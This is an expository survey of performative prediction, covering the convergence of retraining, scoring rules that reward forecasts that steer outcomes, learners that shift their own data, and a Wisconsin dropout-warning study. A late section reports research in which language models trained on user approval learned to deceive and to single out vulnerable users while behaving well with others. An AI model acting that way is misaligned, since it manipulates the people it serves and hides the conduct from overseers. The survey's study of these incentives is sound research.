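Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however weak the response is. Suppose the outcome y equals εθ, the parameter θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is βyθ. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so it is lowest at one end of the range. If the forecaster starts slightly above zero, y is slightly positive and retraining moves the parameter to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining moves it to +1, and it keeps alternating between the two. The stable model is at zero, but retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

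The loss also needs to be smooth. In another example, the loss has a sharp corner, so a small shift in the data can change the gradient abruptly, and retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). With ε = 0.1, these values are 2 and −5. A weaker response (a smaller ε) makes the swings larger.

Retraining can diverge if the response is too strong, even when the loss is well behaved. Suppose the outcome y is 1 + εθ and the loss is (y − θ)², for which γ/β is 1. Each round of retraining then replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, θ approaches 2. With ε = 1, θ grows by 1 every round and no stable model exists. With ε = 1.1, there is a stable model at −10, but retraining from any other starting point moves θ away from it.

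In the last case the response has a jump, so no finite ε describes it. The outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 otherwise. Anna behaves this way, since she always did the opposite of what the analyst said. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0, and no model is stable. An optimal model still exists. It predicts ½ and has a loss of ¼, the same as the best forecast for a fair coin, even though the outcome is completely determined.

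Fixed cutoffs for helping students or treating patients create jumps like this. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice".

### A simulated loan market

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They started from real credit records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten features in their records: how much of their available credit they used, and how many open credit lines and real estate loans they had. The bank predicted default using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, with a penalty on large parameters that made the loss strongly convex.

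The simulated applicants wanted a low predicted risk, but changing a feature carried a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Each applicant's best response was to shift each of the three features by −ε times the model's weight on it. For instance, if a feature had a weight of 0.5, everyone lowered it by 0.5ε standard deviations. A larger ε meant a smaller penalty. The simulation kept each person's default outcome from the original records, so the applicants were only gaming the model.

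Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but did not converge when ε was large. In a smaller version with two features, the researchers could plot the whole performative risk. There, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, and successive models swung back and forth when ε was large.

The theorem's condition was stricter than necessary. The threshold γ/β was about 0.02, and of the values tested for full retraining, only ε = 0.01 was below it. Other runs took a single small step in each round instead of retraining fully. None of these met the corresponding condition, but those with small ε still converged. In some runs, applicants responded implausibly strongly. At ε = 80, for example, a weight of 0.05 would make every applicant shift a feature by four standard deviations.

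The simulation provides little evidence about real borrowers, because the researchers chose the response rule. Every simulated applicant knows the model's exact weights and reacts fully before the next round. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that most institutions keep their models private, so people would usually see only the predictions. They knew of nobody who had recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and observing the population after each one. The simulation also leaves out the bank's own effect on default, since a higher interest rate never causes an applicant to default.

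### When the stable model is the worst one

In the coin example and the small credit simulation, the stable model was nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general bound of 2Lε/γ on the distance between the stable and optimal models, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is about 0.03.

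But L can be so large that the bound is uninformative. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The data point is always z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Retraining converges to the stable model, θ = 0, if ε is below γ/β. If ε is also above γ/(2β), the performative risk is zero at the stable model and negative everywhere else. Widening the allowed range of θ can then make the gap between the stable and optimal models arbitrarily large.

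The coin can behave in the same way as that example, so the trouble does not come from the example's loss, even though that loss is not an ordinary measure of forecasting error. Suppose the coin is fair apart from the forecast (μ = 0) and follows the forecast closely (ε = 0.75), and let θ range from 0 to 0.5 so that every forecast is a valid probability. When X = 1, a forecaster who starts at θ = 0.5 predicts heads with certainty, and the coin lands heads 87.5% of the time. The performative risk is 0.125.

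On those tosses, a forecast of 87.5% would have had a lower loss of 0.109, so the forecaster retrains and adopts it. But the new forecast lowers the coin's actual probability to 78.1%, and the performative risk rises to 0.180. The next round raises it to 0.210. Each new model has a lower loss than the last on the data available when the forecaster trains it, but a higher risk once deployed. Retraining ends with a forecast of 50% for a fair coin, which is correct but has a risk of 0.25, the highest of any permitted model. The optimal model is the one the forecaster started with, because although it was overconfident, it kept the coin predictable.

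Miller and colleagues show that below γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, the performative risk is convex, meaning it has a single valley, provided that the distribution map satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance. A forecaster who can measure performative risk at different points can then work downhill to the optimum. Mixture dominance requires that, for any two models and a third halfway between them, any fixed model predicts the third model's data at least as well as it predicts an equal mixture of the first two models' data. Above γ/(2β), working downhill may not reach the optimum, although some kinds of response keep the risk convex at any strength. One example is an election in which forecasting a wide margin changes the actual margin by an amount proportional to the model's parameters.

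Working downhill requires evidence about what other models would do to the data, and ordinary retraining doesn't collect it.

### Populations with memory

The distribution map gives the population's eventual response but not how long it takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a new route recommendation, whereas loan applicants may need years to learn what a new model rewards. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) therefore let the next population depend on the present one as well as on the deployed model. A model is then stable if the population no longer changes under it and it has the lowest loss on that population. They give conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model and show that it is close to optimal. Their framework also covers groups that adapt at different speeds because some have better information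 or more resources.

A simple form of memory keeps part of the old population in each round and replaces the rest with the response to the new model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, write this as

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ),

where α is the share replaced. Suppose α is ½ for the coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Deploying the ordinary model now raises the chance of heads from 70% to 71% in the first round, instead of straight to 72%. Retraining still approaches 0.222, but each round leaves 55% of the distance instead of 10%. A forecaster who measured the coin's response after one round would find only half of the eventual effect.

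Slow adaptation can also help retraining converge. If ε were −1.5, the coin's bias would shift so far against each forecast that every retraining would overshoot the stable model by more than the last. If half the population carried over each round, the overshoot would shrink to a quarter of its previous size each time, and retraining would converge. Waiting for the population to settle before retraining would make it diverge again.

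Individuals can have memory too. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) model each person's state as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The deployed model influences the transitions, and if it stays in place, the data settle into D(θ). In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the mix of people within each group stays the same, but the group's size depends on how accurate the model is for its members. For example, if members of one group leave a service because it works badly for them, the next model has fewer records of that group to learn from.

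### Several forecasters at once

Drivers often use different navigation apps, and each company's data depend on all the apps' recommendations. The models are jointly stable if, on the data they produce together, no company could reduce its own loss by switching to another model. Each company i has its own ratio εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ. According to Farina and Perdomo, Adhyyan Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that retraining converges if the square root of the sum of the squared ratios is below one. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this reduces to the original condition when there is only one forecaster.

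The condition becomes harder to meet as companies join the market. Suppose each company has a ratio of 0.4, which would easily meet the condition if it were alone. Six companies have a combined figure of 0.98 and still meet the condition, but a seventh raises it to 1.06. Retraining might still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. No company could tell this from its own ratio alone.

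### When the response is strong

Retraining can fail above the threshold, and until recently it was unclear whether another method could find stable models efficiently there. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds one by a small margin, which depends on the accuracy required. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even with squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the parameters. The difficulty arises when there are many parameters and each has to stay within limits, whereas simple algebra is enough when there is only one parameter.

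A forecaster may want to report a range instead of a single number, such as one that contains the outcome 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the ratio that governs the convergence of retraining also determines whether such guarantees are achievable at the point where retraining settles.

A forecaster can get around the hardness result by choosing among several models at random, much as Perdomo did with individual forecasts. Farina and Perdomo show that such a mixture can be stable for any distribution map, even one with jumps. For the person who always defies the forecast, a forecaster that starts at 0 and retrains on all past records, instead of only the latest ones, predicts 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. None of these models is stable, but if the forecaster picks one of them at random, no single replacement would have done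 noticeably better on the resulting data. This is a weak kind of stability, since almost every prediction misses the outcome by about a half.

Finding a mixture this way may take a great many deployments, and a large platform might be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the tolerated error. They also prove that when εβ/γ is at most one, averaging the parameters of the mixture's models gives a single stable model. Unlike the original theorem, this result covers a ratio of exactly one, and the number of deployments doesn't grow as the ratio approaches one.

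Another approach is to penalize large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn one minute of viewing, and each predicted minute adds two more. Retraining from a prediction of zero gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, and the predictions keep growing. Hardt adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the square of the prediction. With a constant of 4, the predictions become 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312 minutes, and converge to a third of a minute. A large enough constant makes the predictions converge however strongly viewing responds to them, and if all videos respond equally, the final predictions are proportional to quality.

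The predictions are inaccurate, though. When the platform predicts a third of a minute, visitors watch for one and two-thirds minutes, five times as long. The predictions still rank videos reliably if audiences respond alike, but a slightly worse video can rank higher if its audience is more responsive. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

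These methods all aim at stability or something close to it. Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of distribution map would make a stable model optimal as well.

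## Two ways to lower error: learning about people and steering them

A performatively optimal model can fit the available data worse than a stable model does and still have the lower risk once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this by splitting performative risk into two terms. Let φ be the model in use now and θ a model that might replace it. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

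PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they behave now, and lowering it is learning in the ordinary sense. The term in brackets is the change in that loss once people have responded to the new model, and lowering this term is steering. A video platform learns when it finds out what its visitors like, and steers when its predictions push them toward videos that suit its objectives better. The equation holds however people respond, because the two copies of Risk(θ, D(φ)) cancel.

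For the coin that follows its forecast, the stable model gives heads a probability of 72.2% when X = 1, and the optimal model gives it 75%. If the forecaster replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the loss on the existing tosses rises by about 0.0008, from 0.2006 to 0.2014. After deployment the coin lands heads slightly more often, and the loss falls by about 0.0014, to 0.2000. The loss ends up lower than it was under the stable model, even though the optimal model describes the coin less accurately.

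The steering term can also increase the forecaster's loss. In the version where the coin is fair apart from the forecast's influence and follows the forecast closely, retraining first lowered the prediction from 100% to 87.5%. This reduced the loss on the existing tosses by 0.016, but it also made the coin less predictable, which added 0.070 to the loss.

The steering term can be negative even if nobody meant to steer. If the forecaster starts with the ordinary model (θ = 0.2) in use and retrains until the model is stable, the stable model's steering term is about −0.001, an accidental benefit of retraining. To steer on purpose, the forecaster would have to estimate how people will respond to a model before deploying it.

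### Accurate forecasts of unpredictable behavior

Steering gains are tiny in the coin example, but they account for nearly all of the difference between the best forecast and the worst in an example Perdomo constructs. In that example, the probability of an event ends up one percentage point above the announced forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is above 50%. If the event is dropping out of school, students who hear 20% drop out 21% of the time, and students who hear 80% drop out 79% of the time.

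Every forecast is off by one percentage point, but the expected squared errors differ widely because they also include the variance of the outcome. Announcing 50% gives an expected squared error of 0.25, announcing 20% gives about 0.17, and announcing 0% gives 0.01.

Suppose the forecaster tells half the students 50% and the other half very slightly more, so that the errors cancel as they did for the voters who always defied their forecasts. This forecaster passes all the continuous calibration tests, but its squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast can do here and no better than guessing at fair coin flips. Telling everyone 0 would make the error 25 times smaller.

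Perdomo also proves that calibration leads to stability in general. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, the loss is squared error, and the calibration tests include the predictions of some set of rival models. Then a forecaster who passes the tests to within ε is stable to within 2ε, meaning that no rival would have beaten it by more than 2ε on the data the forecaster produced. This is because the outcomes look, on these tests, like coin tosses with the forecast probabilities, and the best prediction for such a toss is its probability. But the rivals would have produced different data, and the theorem doesn't cover their error on it.

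Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer actively. This follows only if squared error is all that matters. Announcing 100% has the same squared error as announcing 0%, but 99% of students drop out after the first announcement and 1% after the second. Perdomo notes that the forecaster could instead use a loss that depends on the outcome itself. A school that did this would be steering toward a goal it had chosen and would have to defend on grounds other than accuracy.

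The low error is also poor evidence that the forecaster understands students, because the forecaster can achieve it by knowing only that students do roughly what the forecast says.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Paying a forecaster for accuracy gives them the same reason to steer people. In the bank-run example, announcing that a run was certain scored better than any of the three correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that almost every response function gives the forecaster this kind of incentive.

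With one event and squared error, the reason is short. Let p be the announced probability and R(p) the probability that results. The expected squared error is (p − R)² + R(1 − R). If the forecaster raises p slightly, this changes at the rate

2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p),

where R′(p) is the slope of the response. The first term is the effect of moving the forecast while the outcome's probability stays where it is. The second is the effect of moving that probability. At a correct forecast p equals R(p), so the first term is zero and a very small misstatement costs almost nothing. The second term is zero only if the response is flat at that point or p is exactly one-half. Otherwise the forecaster can improve the score by moving a little away from the truth.

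Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of outcomes and any sufficiently smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. For a smooth response function picked at random from a broad enough family, with probability one no honest forecast has the best expected score. The theorem excludes forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0.

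Setting the rate of change to zero shows that the best-scoring forecast, unless it is 0 or 1, misstates the probability by p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½). In the coin example, the slope R′(p) is 0.1 and the best-scoring forecast of 75% is 25 points above one-half, so the forecast is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points too high.

For other scoring rules, Oesterheld and colleagues bound the error by a product of two factors. The first is the steepness of the response, which measures the forecaster's influence. The second is the slope of a reward curve divided by its curvature, where the curve gives the reward an honest forecaster would expect at each probability if forecasts had no influence. A steeper reward curve increases the gain from moving the outcome, and stronger curvature increases the penalty for misstating the probability. With squared error and two outcomes, the error is at most half the steepest slope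 of the response. With the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the limit is about 0.22 times that slope.

In simulations with two outcomes and linear responses, the largest errors reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5 and shrank again for steeper responses. With squared error and a slope of 0.9, for example, the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 100%, and the outcome's actual probability ends up within five percentage points of it. A very influential forecaster can look accurate because people do what it predicts.

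In the simulations with five outcomes, the error averaged 0.10, but a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The size of the error correlated more strongly with how uneven the correct forecast was (0.41) than with how steep the response was (0.31). That fits the formula for two outcomes, in which the forecaster has nothing to gain when the correct forecast is one-half. However, the simulated forecasters were unusually powerful. The steepest slope averaged about 0.56, and each forecaster knew its response function exactly. The average error of 0.10 is therefore a poor guide to forecasters whose announcements move people only slightly.

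#### Why two outcomes are easier than three

When there are two outcomes, a designer can reduce the error by making the reward's curvature large compared with its slope at every probability p. For example, if the reward for an honest forecast grows in proportion to the exponential e^(Kp), its slope divided by its curvature is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the slope of the response divided by K. If the response is never steeper than 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the forecast within one percentage point of the truth.

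The drawback is that the rewards are uneven. With K at 50, a small mistake lowers the reward about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with such a guarantee, the unevenness grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks.

Even a nearly honest forecaster may profit more from one outcome than another. Of the three correct forecasts in the bank-run example, the exponential rule pays the most for 90%, while the mirror-image rule, based on e^(K(1 − p)), pays the most for 10%. A newspaper paid by the exponential rule would publish almost exactly the right probability but still profit from steering the bank toward a run.

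No rule can do the same with three or more outcomes, for a geometric reason. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and the rewards for honest forecasts form a bowl above it. Contour lines join the forecasts that earn the same reward. A contour can't bend sharply everywhere, because it would soon close up on itself, so some stretch must be nearly straight. A forecaster loses very little reward by moving its forecast along that stretch. The proof constructs a response in which this sideways move shifts the true probabilities up the bowl, making the outcome easier to predict. The forecaster gains more from that shift than it loses by misstating the truth. The argument doesn't apply to two outcomes because the possible forecasts then form a line, which has no sideways direction.

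This impossibility theorem rules out a perfect rule, but it doesn't establish how well the best rule would do. When the response is weak, the proof guarantees only that the error is at least about 0.013 times the slope.

#### A false forecast that nobody checks

Sometimes a forecaster predicts what would happen under each of several actions, and someone else chooses which to take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which can be retold as a medical case. One treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 25%. The forecaster states a probability of cure for each, and the patient picks the treatment with the higher stated probability. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

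If the forecaster is honest, the patient picks the first treatment and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster says that the first treatment cures only 20% of patients, the patient picks the second, which halves their chance of a cure. The expected score nevertheless improves to −0.56, because a likely failure is easier to predict than an even chance. The false forecast is never scored, since nobody takes the first treatment, and the forecasts for the second treatment are perfectly calibrated.

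*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion more generally. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the action people choose, making a separate forecast for each action guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Ordinary scoring rules still generally fail to reward it, but both papers propose scoring methods that would.

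### What minimizing risk does to outcomes

In the medical example, the forecaster improves its score in a way that leaves the patient worse off. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies such side effects in a model simple enough to solve exactly. As with the coin, the forecaster accepts a larger error if that makes the outcome sufficiently more predictable.

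In their model, the forecast and the underlying rate both pull on the outcome. Measure every probability by its distance from 50%, let f be the forecast, and let s be the rate that would occur if forecasts had no influence. The resulting rate is αf + (1 − |α|)s. If α is positive, people move toward the forecast. If it is negative, they move away from it. When each forecast is judged after people have responded, the one with the lowest risk is

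f = (1 − |α|)s / (1 − 2α),

provided that α is below one-half and the answer is a valid probability. If α is one-half or more, the lowest-risk forecast is 0 or 100%.

Tsoy and colleagues apply the model to a company that estimates how often its drug works. A placebo effect makes α positive, because patients who expect the drug to work do better. In their traffic example, α is negative, because forecasting that road A will be the less busy of two roads sends drivers there. The table gives some values from the formula.

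| Case | α | Rate without influence | Forecast with the lowest risk | Resulting rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug, mild placebo effect | 0.2 | 60% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Drug, strong placebo effect | 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| Weaker drug, strong placebo effect | 0.4 | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Road A is less busy | −0.4 | 60% | 53.3% | 54.7% |

The two drugs with a strong placebo effect show that the size of an exaggeration doesn't determine whether it helps patients. More patients recover when the company overstates the better drug's cure rate by 12 points, but fewer recover when it understates the weaker drug's rate by the same amount. If the company had honestly forecast 40% for the weaker drug, 40% of patients would have recovered. Announcing 20% instead lowers its squared loss from 0.240 to 0.232, but leaves eight more patients in every hundred ill.

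When people move away from the forecast, minimizing performative risk can change their behavior less than the simplest alternative would. If a traffic service just repeated the old figure of 60%, the rate would fall to 52%, an error of eight points, while the lowest-risk forecast is off by a little over one. If the simple service kept updating its forecast, its error would eventually disappear, but it would still move traffic further from the original pattern than the risk-minimizing service would.

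Timing also matters, because road forecasts may change so quickly that drivers are still responding to one when the next comes out. A forecaster who makes only one such forecast gains nothing by steering, because the effect arrives too late to help. A forecaster who makes two may sacrifice accuracy on the first to reduce error on the second. Suppose α is 0.4, the rate starts at 60%, and the second loss counts nine-tenths as much as the first. The best plan is to announce 64.2% while the true rate is 60%, and then to announce the new true rate, 61.7%. Over a long series of forecasts, a strong enough influence can make traffic swing back and forth between the two roads. With strong positive feedback, the rate can settle at either of two levels, depending on where it started.

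These results assume a linear response, which Tsoy and colleagues defend as an approximation when the influence is weak. The first row of the table is therefore more believable than the second or third, and its distortion is small.

### Learners that changed their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used deliberately simple tasks to test whether a learning program would find a plan like the traffic forecaster's, accepting a loss now to make later data easier, if nobody asked it to. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning algorithm causes in its own input data. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and they wanted to know which training methods keep it hidden.

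In the first task, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, and so easy to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting each guess to reduce the current error, almost never learned to exploit this.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of selection called population-based training, which runs many copies of the program in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving programs often guessed above 0.5. A copy that happened to guess high received easier data, so its error fell and the selection step duplicated it. This could happen without any program computing that high guesses were useful. Krueger and colleagues used squared error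 as the measure of success both with and without the outer loop.

The second task was a game in which each program played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by one point. The researchers set the programs to value only the current reward, so they should never have cooperated. Selection again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method, also cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward that follows each action. The program usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperative moves came just after other cooperative moves, which had already raised the reward. The method therefore credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one.

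The third experiment simulated a news service. Showing readers a type of article increased their interest in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. In 20 trials, selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The service usually ended up with a single type of reader. The researchers designed the simulation so that any recommender would change its readers, so the evidence is the extra change that selection caused, which appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. Because the recommender was a very small neural network and the readers were invented, the experiment is useful evidence about training methods but much weaker evidence about real news audiences.

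Later work found more elaborate steering in language models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

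The reward in that study was approval instead of predictive accuracy, but the result still shows how learning about people can help a model steer them. A model had to learn which users were vulnerable before it could target them, and this knowledge made the steering more precise. It also made the steering harder to detect, because a random sample of conversations would mostly show good behavior.

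### Can a model trained on past data steer?

Many forecasting models learn only from records of what people have already done. No forecast can change those records, so training on them might seem to give a model no incentive to steer people.

This is right as a description of the training step. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that ordinary training treats each recorded outcome as given. In the formula for the rate of change, it uses the term 2(p − R(p)) and leaves out R′(p)(1 − 2p). If training settles, it settles on a correct forecast, even when the developer keeps adding records that earlier forecasts influenced. This also explains why Krueger and colleagues' program did not steer toward the easier data when trained in the ordinary way. Such a forecaster can still push a bank toward safety or failure, but it doesn't choose between them to improve its score.

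But the training step is seldom the whole process. Oesterheld and colleagues list several common methods that restore the missing term, such as adjusting a model according to the scores its published forecasts received, or searching over training settings and keeping those whose models accumulate the best scores in use. Both methods favor forecasts that make people easier to predict, even if no one intends this.

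A company can do the same when it tries two versions of a product on live users and keeps the more successful one. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) contrasts these live tests with offline benchmarks. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, while a live test scores each model on the tasks its own users bring. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 90% of programming requests and 50% of legal ones. If its users shift from an even mix of the two to 80% programming, its overall success rate rises from 70% to 82%, even though it hasn't improved at either. A company that selects on the live score could favor versions that change their users, even if each version learned only from old records.

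The change may be harmless, because users may have discovered what the assistant does well. *When Both Sides Adapt* notes that a live test can miss a real improvement until users make that discovery. But the live score doesn't show whether users found a better use for the product or the product steered them toward easy requests.

Hudson raises a further possibility that doesn't involve selection. Two rules could fit the historical records equally well: "report what is going to happen" and "publish whatever forecast will have the lowest error". Their forecasts differ only when a model can influence the outcome, so training on old records alone can't settle which rule it has learned. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way may never learn to consider its own effects, but warn that a trained model might pursue a different objective in new situations.

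The experiments by Krueger and colleagues directly support the worry about selection. They don't test Hudson's possibility, which requires a model that can recognize its influence and choose a forecast accordingly. Such a model would also need information about how people respond to forecasts nobody has published yet, and records from before its deployment may contain very little of it.

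## How a forecaster finds out how people will respond

A bank that has used one credit model for years has records only of how borrowers behave at the interest rates that model led it to charge, so it doesn't know how they would behave under a different model. A forecaster sees D(θ) only for models it has already deployed, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that such data usually give no indication of how any other model would perform once deployed. To do better, the bank needs to either find some helpful feature in its old records or try new models on its customers.

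### Using the old forecast as an input

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, look for the helpful features. They consider forecasts that change a person's outcome but not the facts that the forecast was based on. Their method trains a second model, which takes both the facts x and the forecast ŷ that the person received, and estimates the outcome. The target is

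M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | x, do(ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for people with facts x if the forecaster gave them the forecast ŷ. The word "do" means that the forecaster sets the forecast, instead of just noticing which forecast such people happened to get. M is like the response function of 1954, with a separate curve for each kind of person. A bank that knew M could work out the effects of a new credit model before deploying it.

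Ignoring the forecast's effect on the outcome causes an error that more data can't remove. Suppose the outcome is a function of the facts plus α times the forecast. When a new model replaces the old one, the squared loss of a rule fitted to the old records rises by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. If α is 0.5 and forecasts typically change by 0.2, the loss rises by 0.01.

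But recording the forecast isn't always enough to show how people respond to it. Suppose a lender predicts how many payments each borrower will miss in a year. It always predicts ŷ = 2x, where x is the borrower's debt in thousands of dollars, and its records show that borrowers miss y = 3x payments. The forecast may do harm because the lender charges more when it expects missed payments, in which case the true rule is y = x + ŷ. Or the forecast may have no effect, and the true rule is y = 3x. The lender now considers halving all its forecasts.

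| Debt | Old forecast | Missed payments on record | New forecast | Missed payments if y = x + ŷ | Missed payments if y = 3x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $2,000 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| $3,000 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Both rules fit the old records perfectly, but they imply different effects for the new forecasts. A million more records wouldn't show which rule is right, because everyone with the same debt got the same forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that every deterministic forecasting rule has this problem unless the forecaster can assume something more about how the outcome depends on the facts and the forecast.

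The lender can solve this problem by randomizing its forecasts. Suppose it tosses a coin for each borrower and either adds 1 to the forecast or subtracts 1. Among borrowers who owe $2,000, half get a forecast of 3 and half get 5. If the forecast does harm, the two groups miss 5 and 7 payments on average, but if it has no effect, both miss 6. Without further assumptions, the lender learns only the effects of the forecasts it gave, so this experiment can't establish what a forecast of 10 would do to the same borrowers.

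If a lender randomized its forecasts, it would also randomize its interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents that. Other companies may worry that randomizing would harm their users or make their service worse. Some forecasts may already contain randomness for another reason, such as noise a company adds to protect privacy.

Cutoffs can leave a forecaster with no stable model, but they can also make people's responses easier to measure. If the lender sorts borrowers into "safe" and "risky", two people with almost the same debt can get different labels. A sudden jump in missed payments at the cutoff is then probably an effect of the label, provided that everything else about the borrowers changes gradually. This comparison measures the effect only for borrowers near the cutoff. Extending it to everyone requires assuming that the label adds the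 same amount to every borrower's missed payments.

Finally, a smooth deterministic rule can be enough to reveal the forecast's effect if the rule is complicated. Suppose the lender had predicted x² + x, which gives forecasts of 2, 6 and 12 for the three debts, and borrowers had missed 3, 8 and 15 payments. If debt and forecast each have a straight-line effect, only y = x + ŷ fits. But y = x² + 2x, in which the forecast has no effect, also fits. The method works here only if the lender can rule out a curved effect of debt. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this condition to hold often, since modern models tend to be more complex than the patterns they describe. It seems the least safe of their conditions, because a lender that uses a complicated model often believes that default depends on debt in a complicated way.

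The researchers tested the method on US census records, with income as the outcome and a simulated effect of the forecast. With a smooth linear forecasting rule, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast, and it predicted the effects of new forecasts worse than a model that ignored forecasts. When the researchers added even a little noise, rounded the forecasts or made the rule more complex, the second model did as well as one trained directly on data from the new forecasts. The researchers wrote the response rule themselves, so these tests confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold but do not show that real borrowers meet those assumptions. Errors grew as the new forecasts moved further from the old ones, and the researchers recommend changing a deployed model in small steps.

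### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each public middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labeled the student as low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. If that attention helped them graduate on time, the high-risk label would be self-defeating.

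*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 students who received risk scores in eighth grade. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The labels sorted students well, but one can't tell from these figures whether the labels changed anything.

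To find out, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoffs. The system allowed a margin of about 0.03 around each score and applied the high-risk label if the top of that range was below 0.785, so a student with a score of 0.75 was usually labeled high-risk and one with 0.76 was labeled moderate-risk. Students that close together should be nearly identical apart from the label, and the researchers confirmed that those on either side had similar attendance, family income and racial makeup. They included only students within 0.01 of a cutoff, in districts where staff logged in to see the scores at least once a year.

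| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A five-point increase would be substantial, about equal to the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm. When the researchers doubled the width of the band around the cutoff, the estimated effect of the high-risk label fell to 2.4 points. The study began with a huge number of students, but very few were near the cutoff. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about four times as many such students to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points.

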